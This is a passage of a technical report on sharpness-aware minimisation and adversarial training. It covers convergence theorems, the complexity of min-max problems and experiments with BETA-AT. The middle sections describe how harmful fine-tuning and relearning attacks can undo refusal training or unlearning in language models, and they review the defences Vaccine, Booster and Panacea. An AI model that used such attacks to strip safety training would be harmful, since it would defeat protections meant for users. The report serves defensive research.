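on which SAM converges to a nonstationary point for any step size up to 1/β. One such point is θ = −0.1r. The slope there is positive, so the linear step moves to 0.9r. This is the bottom of the next valley, where the gradient is zero, so SAM stops. The linear model has picked the best point in the ball instead of the worst. At θ = −0.1r the slope of ℓ is 0.165βr, and the nearest minimum is 0.2r away.

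"Nonstationary" refers to the plain loss ℓ. The sine repeats every 1.2r and the ball is 2r wide, so every ball contains a peak. The worst-case loss φ is therefore constant, and every θ minimises it. The example proves that SAM can fail to minimise ℓ and that its linear step can be as wrong as possible, but it doesn't show SAM stopping at a bad point of φ.

Mini-batches cause a different problem for SAM because they change its objective. Adversarial training perturbs each example separately, so a mini-batch gives an unbiased gradient. SAM's objective applies one δ to the whole dataset, but the usual implementation computes a new δ̂ from each batch. This replaces the maximum of the average loss with the average of the batches' maximum losses, which is at least as large. Si and Yun show that, when the perturbation and the update use the same batch, SAM can stay a fixed distance from the minimum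 of a strongly convex loss. For losses that are convex but not strongly convex, the excess loss can be arbitrarily large whatever the radius.

### Conditions under which SAM converges

The quadratic needs only shrinking steps, and Khanh, Mordukhovich and colleagues (2024), in *Fundamental Convergence Analysis of Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, prove that this holds for convex losses in general. If the step sizes ηₖ have an infinite sum but a finite sum of squares, the gradient comes arbitrarily close to zero, even at a constant radius. For nonconvex losses they also need the radius to shrink. Their conditions are

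ηₖ → 0, Σηₖ = ∞ and Σηₖrₖ < ∞,

with rₖ eventually below 2/β. The gradient then converges to zero. They assume full gradients and a finite β, and for SAM itself they prove no rate.

The theorem allows the radius to shrink extremely slowly. With ηₖ = 1/k, the schedule rₖ = C/k^0.001 is enough. Khanh and colleagues take this to justify a constant radius in practice, since the two are nearly indistinguishable. But the radius is still 98.6% of C after a million updates, and halving it takes 2¹⁰⁰⁰ updates, or about 10³⁰¹, so the theorem describes only what happens after far more updates than anyone could run. On the sine loss built for radius C, any feasible run would remain near the nonstationary point.

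Shrinking the radius faster gives usable rates. *Make Sharpness-Aware Minimization Stronger* (2022) lets the radius and step size both fall like 1/√t and bounds the average squared gradient norm by a term of order log T/√T. *VASSO* (2025) uses a radius of order 1/√T and removes the logarithm, so its rate matches that of stochastic gradient descent up to a constant. Oikonomou and Loizou (2025), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, under which ‖∇ℓ‖² is at least 2μ times the excess loss, so every stationary point is a global minimum. They show that the expected excess loss falls like 1/t if the radius and step size both do, under a noise condition weaker than bounded variance. With full gradients and a constant radius and step size, their bound leaves a remainder that shrinks with the radius.

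Adly and Le instead tie the radius to the gradient. For normalised SAM, their rule is

radius = min(r, q‖g‖/β), with 0 < q < 1.

The perturbation can then change the gradient by at most a fraction q of its length, so with a step size η of at most 1/β, every update lowers ℓ. With full gradients and an initial excess loss Δ, the smallest gradient norm over T updates is at most √(2Δ/(η(1 − q²)T)).

They tested this on the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a curved valley. Normalised SAM still had a gradient norm of 0.0033 when it hit the limit of 800,001 gradient evaluations. The clipped method, which they ran with a related, partly normalised perturbation, reached a gradient norm of 10⁻⁸ after 174,433 evaluations, while plain gradient descent got there in 87,228. Clipping therefore restored convergence, but the perturbation did not help reach a stationary point of ℓ.

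Both the clipping rule and the proofs need a finite β, which the loss of a multi-layer network lacks when its weights are unbounded. Oikonomou and Loizou's 2026 paper weakens this assumption by letting the curvature grow with the gradient, up to L₀ + L₁‖g‖. The loss θ⁴/4 satisfies this with L₀ = 4 and L₁ = 1, although its curvature is unbounded. The new rule perturbs by

δ̂ = ρg/(L₀ + L₁‖g‖)

and divides the descent step by the same kind of bound, evaluated at the perturbed point. For suitable ρ and step parameters, the smallest squared gradient norm is of order 1/T for nonconvex losses with full gradients. A second version scales by the loss instead of the gradient and had the highest mean accuracy in all four image-classification comparisons with tuned SAM variants. Those runs used mini-batches, which the theorems do not cover.

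### Converging to the wrong objective

The convex result of Khanh and colleagues allows a constant radius, but the other remedies make the perturbation vanish near a stationary point or as training gets longer. As the radius goes to zero, φ becomes ℓ and SAM becomes gradient descent, so these theorems establish convergence for the plain loss rather than for the original fixed-radius problem.

A short calculation relates the two. The Moreau envelope's gradient G, for φ at the fixed radius r, is a weighted average of gradients of ℓ at points within ‖G‖/(2β) + r of θ. Therefore

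‖G‖ ≤ 2‖∇ℓ(θ)‖ + 2βr.

This gives 4βr at the floor of constant-radius SAM, where ‖∇ℓ‖ = βr, and 2βr at an exact stationary point of ℓ, so removing the floor improves the guarantee for φ by at most a factor of two. The small-set theorem, which lists SAM as an application, does not justify the linear step any better, because it requires 400βr ≤ ε for linearised training but only 48βr ≤ ε for ordinary training.

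The loss ℓ(x, y) = (xy − 1)², which Si and Yun plot, shows how the objectives differ. Every point with xy = 1 minimises ℓ. For r = 0.05, the worst-case loss is about 0.011 at (2, 0.5) and 0.005 at (1, 1). Constant-radius SAM moves along the curve of minimisers towards (1, 1), the flattest one. The unnormalised variant, whose perturbation shrinks with the gradient, stops at a nearby minimiser, much as gradient descent does. It therefore makes less progress on φ, even though it has the better convergence theorem for ℓ.

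Practical schedules can combine the two. *Fix the Loss, Not the Radius* (2026) sets the intended increase in loss and solves for the radius. Because this makes the radius large when the gradient is small, the method caps the radius and reduces the intended increase to zero in the last epochs. The perturbation can then influence which region training enters before the final phase settles on a minimum of ℓ.

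### Perturbing hidden states in language models

Developers train a language model to refuse harmful requests, but later fine-tuning on a customer's data can undo this if the data contain harmful examples. Vaccine, a defence applied during the earlier safety training, addresses the drift that such fine-tuning causes in the model's internal representations. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), Vaccine solves a min-max problem in which the inner step looks for the bounded perturbation that most increases the safety-training loss.

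*Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) builds on this method. If hₗ is the output of the attention module in layer l, the training problem is

minimise over θ the maximum safety-training loss when each hₗ becomes hₗ + δₗ, with ‖δₗ‖ ≤ ρ.

In a single inner step, the program computes the gradient with respect to hₗ and scales it to a fixed length. This is the SAM maximiser, applied to hₗ instead of the weights. The weight update then uses the loss computed with the perturbations in place.

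SAM's convergence theorems do not carry over, because the loss is no longer a function of θ + δ. The three smoothness constants can differ again, and coupling may be weak or strong. Perturbing several layers at once also makes the linear approximation less accurate, because a change in an early layer alters the input of every later one. Consider a toy chain of 32 layers in which layer l multiplies the signal by 1 + δₗ, the signal starts at 1, and the loss is its final value. With ρ = 0.1 for each layer, the linearised loss is 4.2 and the true loss is 21.1. If one budget of 0.1 covers all 32 layers together, the linearised loss is 1.57 and the true loss is 1.75. The linearisation gives the right direction in both cases, but its accuracy depends on how the budget is divided.

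According to the survey, Vaccine is sensitive to the size of the perturbation, and a poor setting can make the defence fail or training unstable. *Panacea* (2025) fine-tuned models on data of which 10% was harmful, and found that enough fine-tuning steps could still overcome Vaccine and RepNoise, another defence applied before fine-tuning. This is unsurprising, because a bound on ‖δₗ‖ offers no protection once fine-tuning has moved the representations further than ρ. *Panacea* also tried adding random noise to the weights after fine-tuning. This restored safe behaviour but reduced performance on the intended task, so *Panacea* looked for a more carefully chosen perturbation.

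### Weights that should survive later fine-tuning

A weight perturbation can stand in for the later fine-tuning more directly. Booster, which the survey also describes, simulates a harmful update during safety training and penalises the resulting fall in the loss on harmful answers, ℓ_h. (A lower ℓ_h means that the model gives such answers more readily.) If the simulated update is a gradient step of length α, the penalty is

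ℓ_h(θ) − ℓ_h(θ − α∇ℓ_h/‖∇ℓ_h‖) ≈ α‖∇ℓ_h‖.

To first order this is a gradient penalty, but evaluating the true loss after the step can reveal danger that the linear term misses. Suppose ℓ_h = 1 − 5θ² and θ = 0.001. For α = 0.1, the linear term is 0.001, while the actual fall is 0.051. A small step can therefore lower the harmful loss substantially even where its gradient is almost zero. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* combines this kind of weight perturbation with the one on hidden states.

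Unlearning has a similar aim. It tries to remove particular knowledge from a trained model, and a relearning attack restores that knowledge by brief fine-tuning. A sharpness-aware objective for this purpose is

minimise over θ: max ℓ_f(θ + δ) over ‖δ‖₂ ≤ r, plus λℓ_r(θ),

where ℓ_f is low when the model has forgotten the target data and ℓ_r is low when it keeps its other abilities. One normalised gradient step on ℓ_f supplies δ̂. In the experiments of *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (2025), SAM was a particularly effective way of smoothing the loss against relearning, and it also helped against jailbreak prompts. *Beyond Superficial Unlearning* (2026) applies SAM to models that process both images and text, to stop erased hallucinations from returning.

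The second loss can improve SAM's convergence. In the quadratic example, SAM cycled because the gradient that sets the perturbation vanished at the minimum and reversed direction across it. Here ∇ℓ_f usually stays nonzero at the solution, where it balances the gradient of λℓ_r. With ℓ_f = (θ − 1)²/2, ℓ_r = (θ + 1)²/2 and λ = 1, the update near zero uses the gradient 2θ − r. With r fixed at 0.05 and a small constant step size, a run that starts near zero converges to θ = 0.025, the exact minimiser of the worst-case objective.

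The nonconvex theorems above assume the loss is bounded below, so they do not apply to some forget losses. For example, if unlearning simply maximises the cross-entropy on the target data, ℓ_f is the negative cross-entropy, which has no lower bound.

Even an exact solution protects only against fine-tuning that stays within distance r of the trained weights. With gradients of length 1 and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, plain gradient descent needs at least 1,000 updates to leave a ball of radius 0.01, and larger gradients or learning rates reduce that number in proportion. As with FGSM, the loss at θ + δ̂ is only a lower bound on the worst case inside the ball. The SAM step can land on the least harmful point in the ball, as the sine example shows, so a low training loss under the SAM perturbation is weak evidence that relearning will be hard.

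## What a stationary point says about robustness

Most of the convergence theorems for networks guarantee only a nearly stationary point of φ, and such a point can be a useless classifier. Suppose every weight and bias of a ten-class network is zero and the training classes are equally common. The network gives each class a probability of 0.1 for every input, so perturbations have no effect and the linearised loss is exact. The average gradient in the parameters is also zero, because the ten classes' contributions to the output-layer gradient cancel and the zero output weights block the gradient to earlier layers. This network is therefore an ε-stationary point of φ for every ε, with a loss of 2.30 and an accuracy of 10%. Training from random weights is unlikely to end there, but the theorems do not exclude it.

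### Why theory settles for so little

A global minimum of φ is out of reach for a nonconvex loss, but one could hope for a pair (θ, δ) that neither player can improve by a short move. Daskalakis, Skoulakis and Zampetakis (2020), in *The Complexity of Constrained Min-Max Optimization*, determined how hard such pairs are to find. They call (θ, δ) a local min-max point if the defender cannot lower f by more than ε by moving θ a distance of at most s, and the attacker cannot raise f by more than ε by moving δ that far. If f changes at a rate of at most G and its gradient at a rate of at most L, the answer depends on s:

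- For s below ε/G, every allowed pair qualifies.
- For s below √(2ε/L), such a pair always exists, but finding one is PPAD-complete once s is at least √(ε/L).
- For s comparable to the diameter of the allowed set, there may be no such pair, and deciding whether one exists is NP-hard.

With ε = 0.01 and G = L = 1, the problem is trivial below 0.01, and the hardness result applies from 0.1 upwards. Finding a point where the whole gradient of f is small is no easier. When each player chooses from the cube [0, 1]^d, with L = d, G = √d and f taking values between −1 and 1, it is NP-hard to decide whether the gradient has norm at most 1/24 at any point.

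PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, though the proof that one exists gives no fast way to find it. The typical problem is to start from one end of a path in a huge directed graph, where every node has at most one edge in and one edge out, and find another end. Another end must exist, but the path may be exponentially long. Computing Nash equilibria of ordinary games is equally hard, and nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem.

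Daskalakis and colleagues also proved, without relying on such conjectures, that any algorithm that learns about f only by querying its values and gradients needs a number of queries exponential in at least one of 1/ε, L, G and d. For minimisation, projected gradient descent needs only on the order of L/ε queries if f lies between −1 and 1. Minimisation is easier because every step lowers f, so the path cannot return to where it started. In a min-max problem, the defender's moves lower f and the attacker's moves raise it, so the path can cycle and the value of f is a poor measure of progress.

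These proofs do not cover adversarial training, because they require the two players' variables to stay close to each other, whereas an attacker's box does not depend on the network's weights. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization with Product Constraints* (Bernasconi and Castiglioni, 2026) removes this requirement and proves PPAD-hardness when each player has a separate cube. The objective used in the proof encodes the gates of a circuit in the distances between the players' variables. At any solution, either all the gates are consistent, which solves a hard circuit problem, or some variables nearly coincide where they should not, which solves a second hard problem embedded in the objective.

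Several results followed within months. *The Complexity of Min-Max Optimization for Quadratic Polynomials* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues, 2026) shows that the problem stays hard for quadratic polynomials in which no variable is squared and each appears in at most three terms. If every term multiplied one of the defender's variables by one of the attacker's, the problem would be convex-concave and easy, so the difficulty comes from terms that multiply two variables belonging to the same player. *The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (2026) proves PPAD-completeness for cubic objectives of this kind at tolerances below n⁻³⁹, far smaller than anyone would use in training. *Min-Max Optimization Requires Exponentially Many Queries* (2026) extends the query bound to the case where each player has a separate cube and the dimension grows. *CLS Hardness of 2D Min-Max Optimization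 with Product Constraints* (2026) proves a weaker form of hardness even when each player controls a single number. A grid search solves that case in time polynomial in L/ε, so the result matters only when the tolerance is extremely small or the curvature extremely sharp.

All these results concern pairs (θ, δ), not stationary points of φ. If θ is stationary for φ and has a single worst perturbation δ\*, then (θ, δ\*) satisfies the first-order conditions for both players. If several perturbations tie for worst, pairing θ with one of them may not satisfy these conditions. The small-set theorem of Ostrovskii and colleagues does not contradict the hardness results, because it requires the attacker's set to have diameter below a multiple of ε, while a cube of side 1 has diameter √d. The hardness results explain why a theorem for general losses needs an extra assumption, such as a small set, concavity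 in δ or a near-exact attack, but they do not show that training any particular network is hard.

### The best defence and the equilibrium

Game theorists call minimising φ a Stackelberg problem, because the defender moves first. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player gains by moving alone. If (θ\*, δ\*) is a Nash equilibrium over all allowed moves, θ\* also minimises φ, because for every θ

φ(θ\*) = f(θ\*, δ\*) ≤ f(θ, δ\*) ≤ φ(θ).

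The two approaches differ when no such equilibrium exists or when an algorithm checks only first-order conditions. In the cubic example θδ − δ³/3, with δ between −2 and 2, φ is smallest at θ = 1. The slope in θ is δ, so the defender's condition requires δ = 0. When δ = 0, the slope in δ is θ, so the only first-order Nash point is (0, 0). This point is not a local equilibrium, because at θ = 0 the attacker can raise the loss by moving δ slightly below zero.

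At θ = 1, the perturbations −2 and 1 give equal loss. If the attacker plays −2 a third of the time and 1 otherwise, the average perturbation is zero and the expected loss is 2/3 for every θ. Neither player can gain by changing strategy, so the minimiser of φ belongs to an equilibrium if the attacker can randomise. This works because f is linear in θ. A training program that follows one perturbation at a time cannot represent this equilibrium.

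Ostrovskii and colleagues use the example to argue for minimising φ, and add that their conclusions still hold if θ must lie between 0 and 4. But then (4, −2) is a first-order Nash point too, because the slope in δ is zero and the slope in θ is −2, but θ cannot increase further. At this point the attacker has chosen the least harmful perturbation in the whole interval, with a loss of −16/3, while the worst-case loss is 16/3, eight times the minimum of φ. This strengthens their case, since a first-order Nash point may give no information about the worst perturbation.

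### Alternating best responses

Even when an equilibrium exists and is robust, alternating between attacker and defender may not reach it. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (Balcan, Pukdee and colleagues, 2022) proves this for linear classifiers trained with the hinge loss and weight decay. The attacker perturbs every example optimally against the current classifier, and the defender then trains a new classifier to completion on the perturbed data. The features are independent given the label y = ±1, and feature i has mean yμᵢ. A feature is non-robust if |μᵢ| ≤ r, because the attacker can then cancel or reverse its mean.

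Suppose a feature has mean μᵢ = 0.01 for the positive class and the attack can shift it by up to r = 0.02. If the classifier gives the feature a positive weight, the attack moves the mean from 0.01 to −0.01, and the next classifier gives the feature a negative weight. The attack then moves the mean from 0.01 to 0.03, and the weight turns positive again. Balcan and colleagues show that the weights never converge if there are enough such features and the weight decay is strong enough, under further conditions on the data.

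At a Nash equilibrium, the attacker can shift the mean of each non-robust feature to zero, so the classifier can learn nothing from that feature. Every equilibrium has the same classifier, which gives all these features zero weight. Minimising φ directly also gives them zero weight.

In an experiment with 2,000 non-robust features and one robust feature that matches the label 70% of the time, alternating training reached 100% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy, while direct minimisation reached 70% on both. On the digits 0 and 1 from MNIST at r = 64/255, robust accuracy after ten rounds was about 20% for alternating training and 80% for direct minimisation.

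In the MNIST runs, the alternating program took five gradient steps on each set of perturbations. With one step, the two methods had similar robust accuracy, which Balcan and colleagues found surprising. Danskin's theorem explains this result, because the alternating program does subgradient descent on φ if the attack is fresh and exact before every step. With two steps per attack, robust accuracy fell by about 10 points, and with three by almost 20. Ordinary PGD training computes a new attack for every update, so the failure is mainly evidence against reusing old perturbations.

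### An attacker who only climbs

Another response to the hardness results is to limit the attacker. *Greedy Adversarial Equilibrium* (Mangoubi and Vishnoi, 2020) lets the attacker move δ only along greedy paths, on which the loss either rises faster than ε or curves upwards by more than a set amount. The greedy maximum is the highest loss at the end of any such path from the current δ. At a greedy adversarial equilibrium, δ is approximately a local maximum of the loss, and θ is approximately a local minimum of the greedy maximum. Because the greedy maximum can jump as θ changes, the definition caps it at its current value and then averages it over small random changes in θ before testing for a local minimum.

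Mangoubi and Vishnoi prove that such a point exists for every bounded loss whose second derivatives change at a bounded rate. Their algorithm finds one from any starting point with probability at least 9/10, using an amount of computation polynomial in the dimension, 1/ε and the other constants. Local min-max points are not guaranteed to exist at larger distances. For example, sin(θ + δ) has none when s lies between √ε and 0.01.

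The theorem does not apply directly to adversarial training because it assumes that δ is unconstrained and that the loss is bounded, whereas cross-entropy has no upper bound. The algorithm also updates θ using only loss values, so the computation it needs grows with the number of parameters and is prohibitive for a network with millions of them.

The equilibrium also depends on the starting point and can be a poor defence. When the definition is applied to the cubic example, (0, 0) satisfies it for every ε > 0. The slope and curvature in δ are both zero there, so no greedy path can start and the greedy maximum is zero. The greedy maximum is at least zero for every other θ, so the defender cannot lower it by moving. The worst perturbation at θ = 0 is δ = −2, which a climbing attacker never reaches.

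### Different objectives for attacker and defender

So far, this report has treated φ, the worst-case training loss, as the right quantity to minimise. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023) dispute this in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*. The goal is to reduce classification errors under attack, and cross-entropy, suitably scaled, is a smooth upper bound on the error. Minimising this bound makes sense for the defender, but an attacker who maximises it may raise the loss without causing an error.

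Suppose a classifier has ten classes, and one perturbation gives the correct class a probability of 0.11, one wrong class 0.09 and each of the others 0.10. The prediction is still correct, and the cross-entropy loss is 2.21. Another perturbation gives the correct class 0.49 and a single wrong class 0.51. The prediction is now wrong, but the loss is only 0.71, so an attacker who maximises cross-entropy prefers the first perturbation.

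Robey and colleagues also construct a linear classifier where this happens. For an input (x₁, x₂), the three class scores are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, −1), the first class is correct, and the attacker may move the input by a Euclidean distance of up to 0.8. Cross-entropy is largest, at 0.97, for the perturbation (0, 0.8), which leaves the scores at 0.2, 0 and 0, so the prediction stays correct. The perturbation (0.57, 0.57) has a lower loss, 0.92, but causes an error because it raises the third score to 0.57 and lowers the first to 0.43. Maximising cross-entropy raises both wrong scores relative to the correct one, but an error requires only one of them to exceed it.

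They therefore separate the two objectives. With s_j for the score of class j, the bilevel problem is

minimise over θ: F(θ) = f(θ, δ\*), where δ\* and j\* maximise s_j(x + δ) − s_y(x + δ) over ‖δ‖ ≤ r and j ≠ y.

δ\* causes an error if the maximum is positive, and no allowed perturbation does if it is negative. This problem is equivalent to maximising the classification error, but its objective is continuous, so gradient methods can work on it. Their attack, BETA (best targeted attack), runs a separate gradient search for each wrong class and keeps the perturbation with the largest score difference. BETA-AT trains on the cross-entropy at that perturbation.

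With two classes, cross-entropy rises whenever the score difference rises, so the same perturbation maximises both. This also holds for the reflected loss of Mianjy and Arora. The argument therefore applies only when there are at least three classes. Robey's thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), repeats the argument.

### What the worst-case loss still guarantees

Robey and colleagues write that the usual surrogate "voids all guarantees" on robustness. This goes too far. A misclassified input gives the correct class a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least ln 2, or 0.693. If φ on an example is below 0.693, no allowed perturbation can make the network misclassify it. Averaged over the data,

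share of examples with an adversarial error ≤ F/ln 2 ≤ φ/ln 2.

The first inequality holds because δ\* causes an error whenever any perturbation can, and the second because φ is the largest loss over all perturbations. An average φ of 0.3 therefore guarantees a robust accuracy of at least 57%. The bilevel and min-max objectives both give bounds, but the bilevel bound is tighter.

The guarantee needs the true value of φ, but PGD gives only a lower bound. The guarantee is also vacuous once the average loss exceeds 0.693, even if many examples are safe. With ten classes, an attack on the cross-entropy loss is certain to have caused an error only when the loss exceeds ln 10, or 2.30, because the model gives the true class of any correctly classified input a probability of at least 0.1. Between 0.693 and 2.30, the input may or may not be misclassified, so the two attackers can disagree.

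Whether minimising a surrogate eventually minimises the robust error is a separate question. Robey et al. cite Bao et al. and Meunier et al., who claim that, for linear models, no convex surrogate has the pointwise property this requires. They also cite Awasthi et al., who dispute that claim.

The min-max form still has a practical advantage for convergence proofs because Danskin's theorem applies to φ but not to F, which can also jump when the worst wrong class changes. BETA-AT treats δ\* as a constant anyway. A smoothed version weights the perturbations for all the wrong classes by an exponential function of their score differences, which removes the jump from switching classes. The paper shows that the exact attack is optimal but does not show that training converges.

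### What changing the objective achieved

Robey and colleagues trained 18-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 at r = 8/255. The table gives test accuracy in per cent for the version of each network that did best on validation data and for the final version. Robust accuracy is the lowest accuracy under any of five attacks: FGSM, PGD with 10 and 40 steps, ten-step BETA, and APGD, which adapts its step size. TRADES and MART are variants of PGD training with a modified loss.

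| Training | Clean, best | Robust, best | Robust, last |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 81.96 | 40.30 | 0.00 |
| PGD, 10 steps | 83.71 | 43.64 | 39.45 |
| TRADES, 10 steps | 81.64 | 43.34 | 40.97 |
| MART, 10 steps | 78.80 | 44.81 | 41.12 |
| BETA-AT, 10 steps | 85.37 | 44.32 | 44.12 |
| BETA-AT, 20 steps | 82.11 | 45.27 | 45.25 |

The attacker's objective makes little difference when the best version of each network is used. BETA-AT with ten steps is 0.7 points ahead of PGD training and 0.5 points behind MART. Under APGD alone, PGD training reaches 44.36% and ten-step BETA-AT reaches 44.32%.

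When training continues to the last version, PGD training loses 4.2 points and BETA-AT loses 0.2. Robey and colleagues conclude that robust overfitting comes from using the wrong objective for the attacker. The experiment does not isolate that cause, because BETA-AT also runs nine searches per image, while PGD runs one. With ten steps, BETA-AT needs about 91 gradient evaluations per update instead of 11. Training on nine targeted cross-entropy attacks would separate the effect of the objective from that of the additional searches.

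BETA is convincing as a test. On nine leading robust models, 30 steps from a single start gave accuracies within 0.17 points of AutoAttack's in about a fifth of the time. But one of AutoAttack's four components, a targeted version of APGD, also aims at one wrong class at a time, and it did as well as BETA or slightly better on every model. Evaluators were therefore already using much of BETA's idea in their strongest attacks.

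### What to check besides convergence

A proof can hold for the problem that the training program solves and still be little evidence of accuracy under strong attacks. At a tolerance loose enough for the small-set condition to hold at r = 8/255, even ordinary training on clean images has a guarantee, although it produces networks with almost no robustness at that radius. The worst-case loss at the final weights must therefore be measured separately. Attacks cannot provide the upper bound that the guarantee based on ln 2 requires, but the penalised problem of Sinha and colleagues can if a limit on curvature is known.

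Measuring robust accuracy also requires attacks stronger than the one used in training. After catastrophic overfitting, the last FGSM-trained network in these experiments classified 94.22% of FGSM examples correctly and none of the APGD examples. One strong attack may not be enough either, since the last PGD-trained network had an accuracy of 42.62% under APGD but 39.45% under 40-step PGD. AutoAttack counts an image as robust only if all four of its attacks fail, but the resulting accuracy is still an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

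Finally, the theorems for general losses describe only the objective on the training set. Robust overfitting can lower accuracy on new images as training continues, so choosing when to stop requires evaluating the model on held-out images with a multi-step attack. The final accuracy should be measured on test images that weren't used to make that choice.
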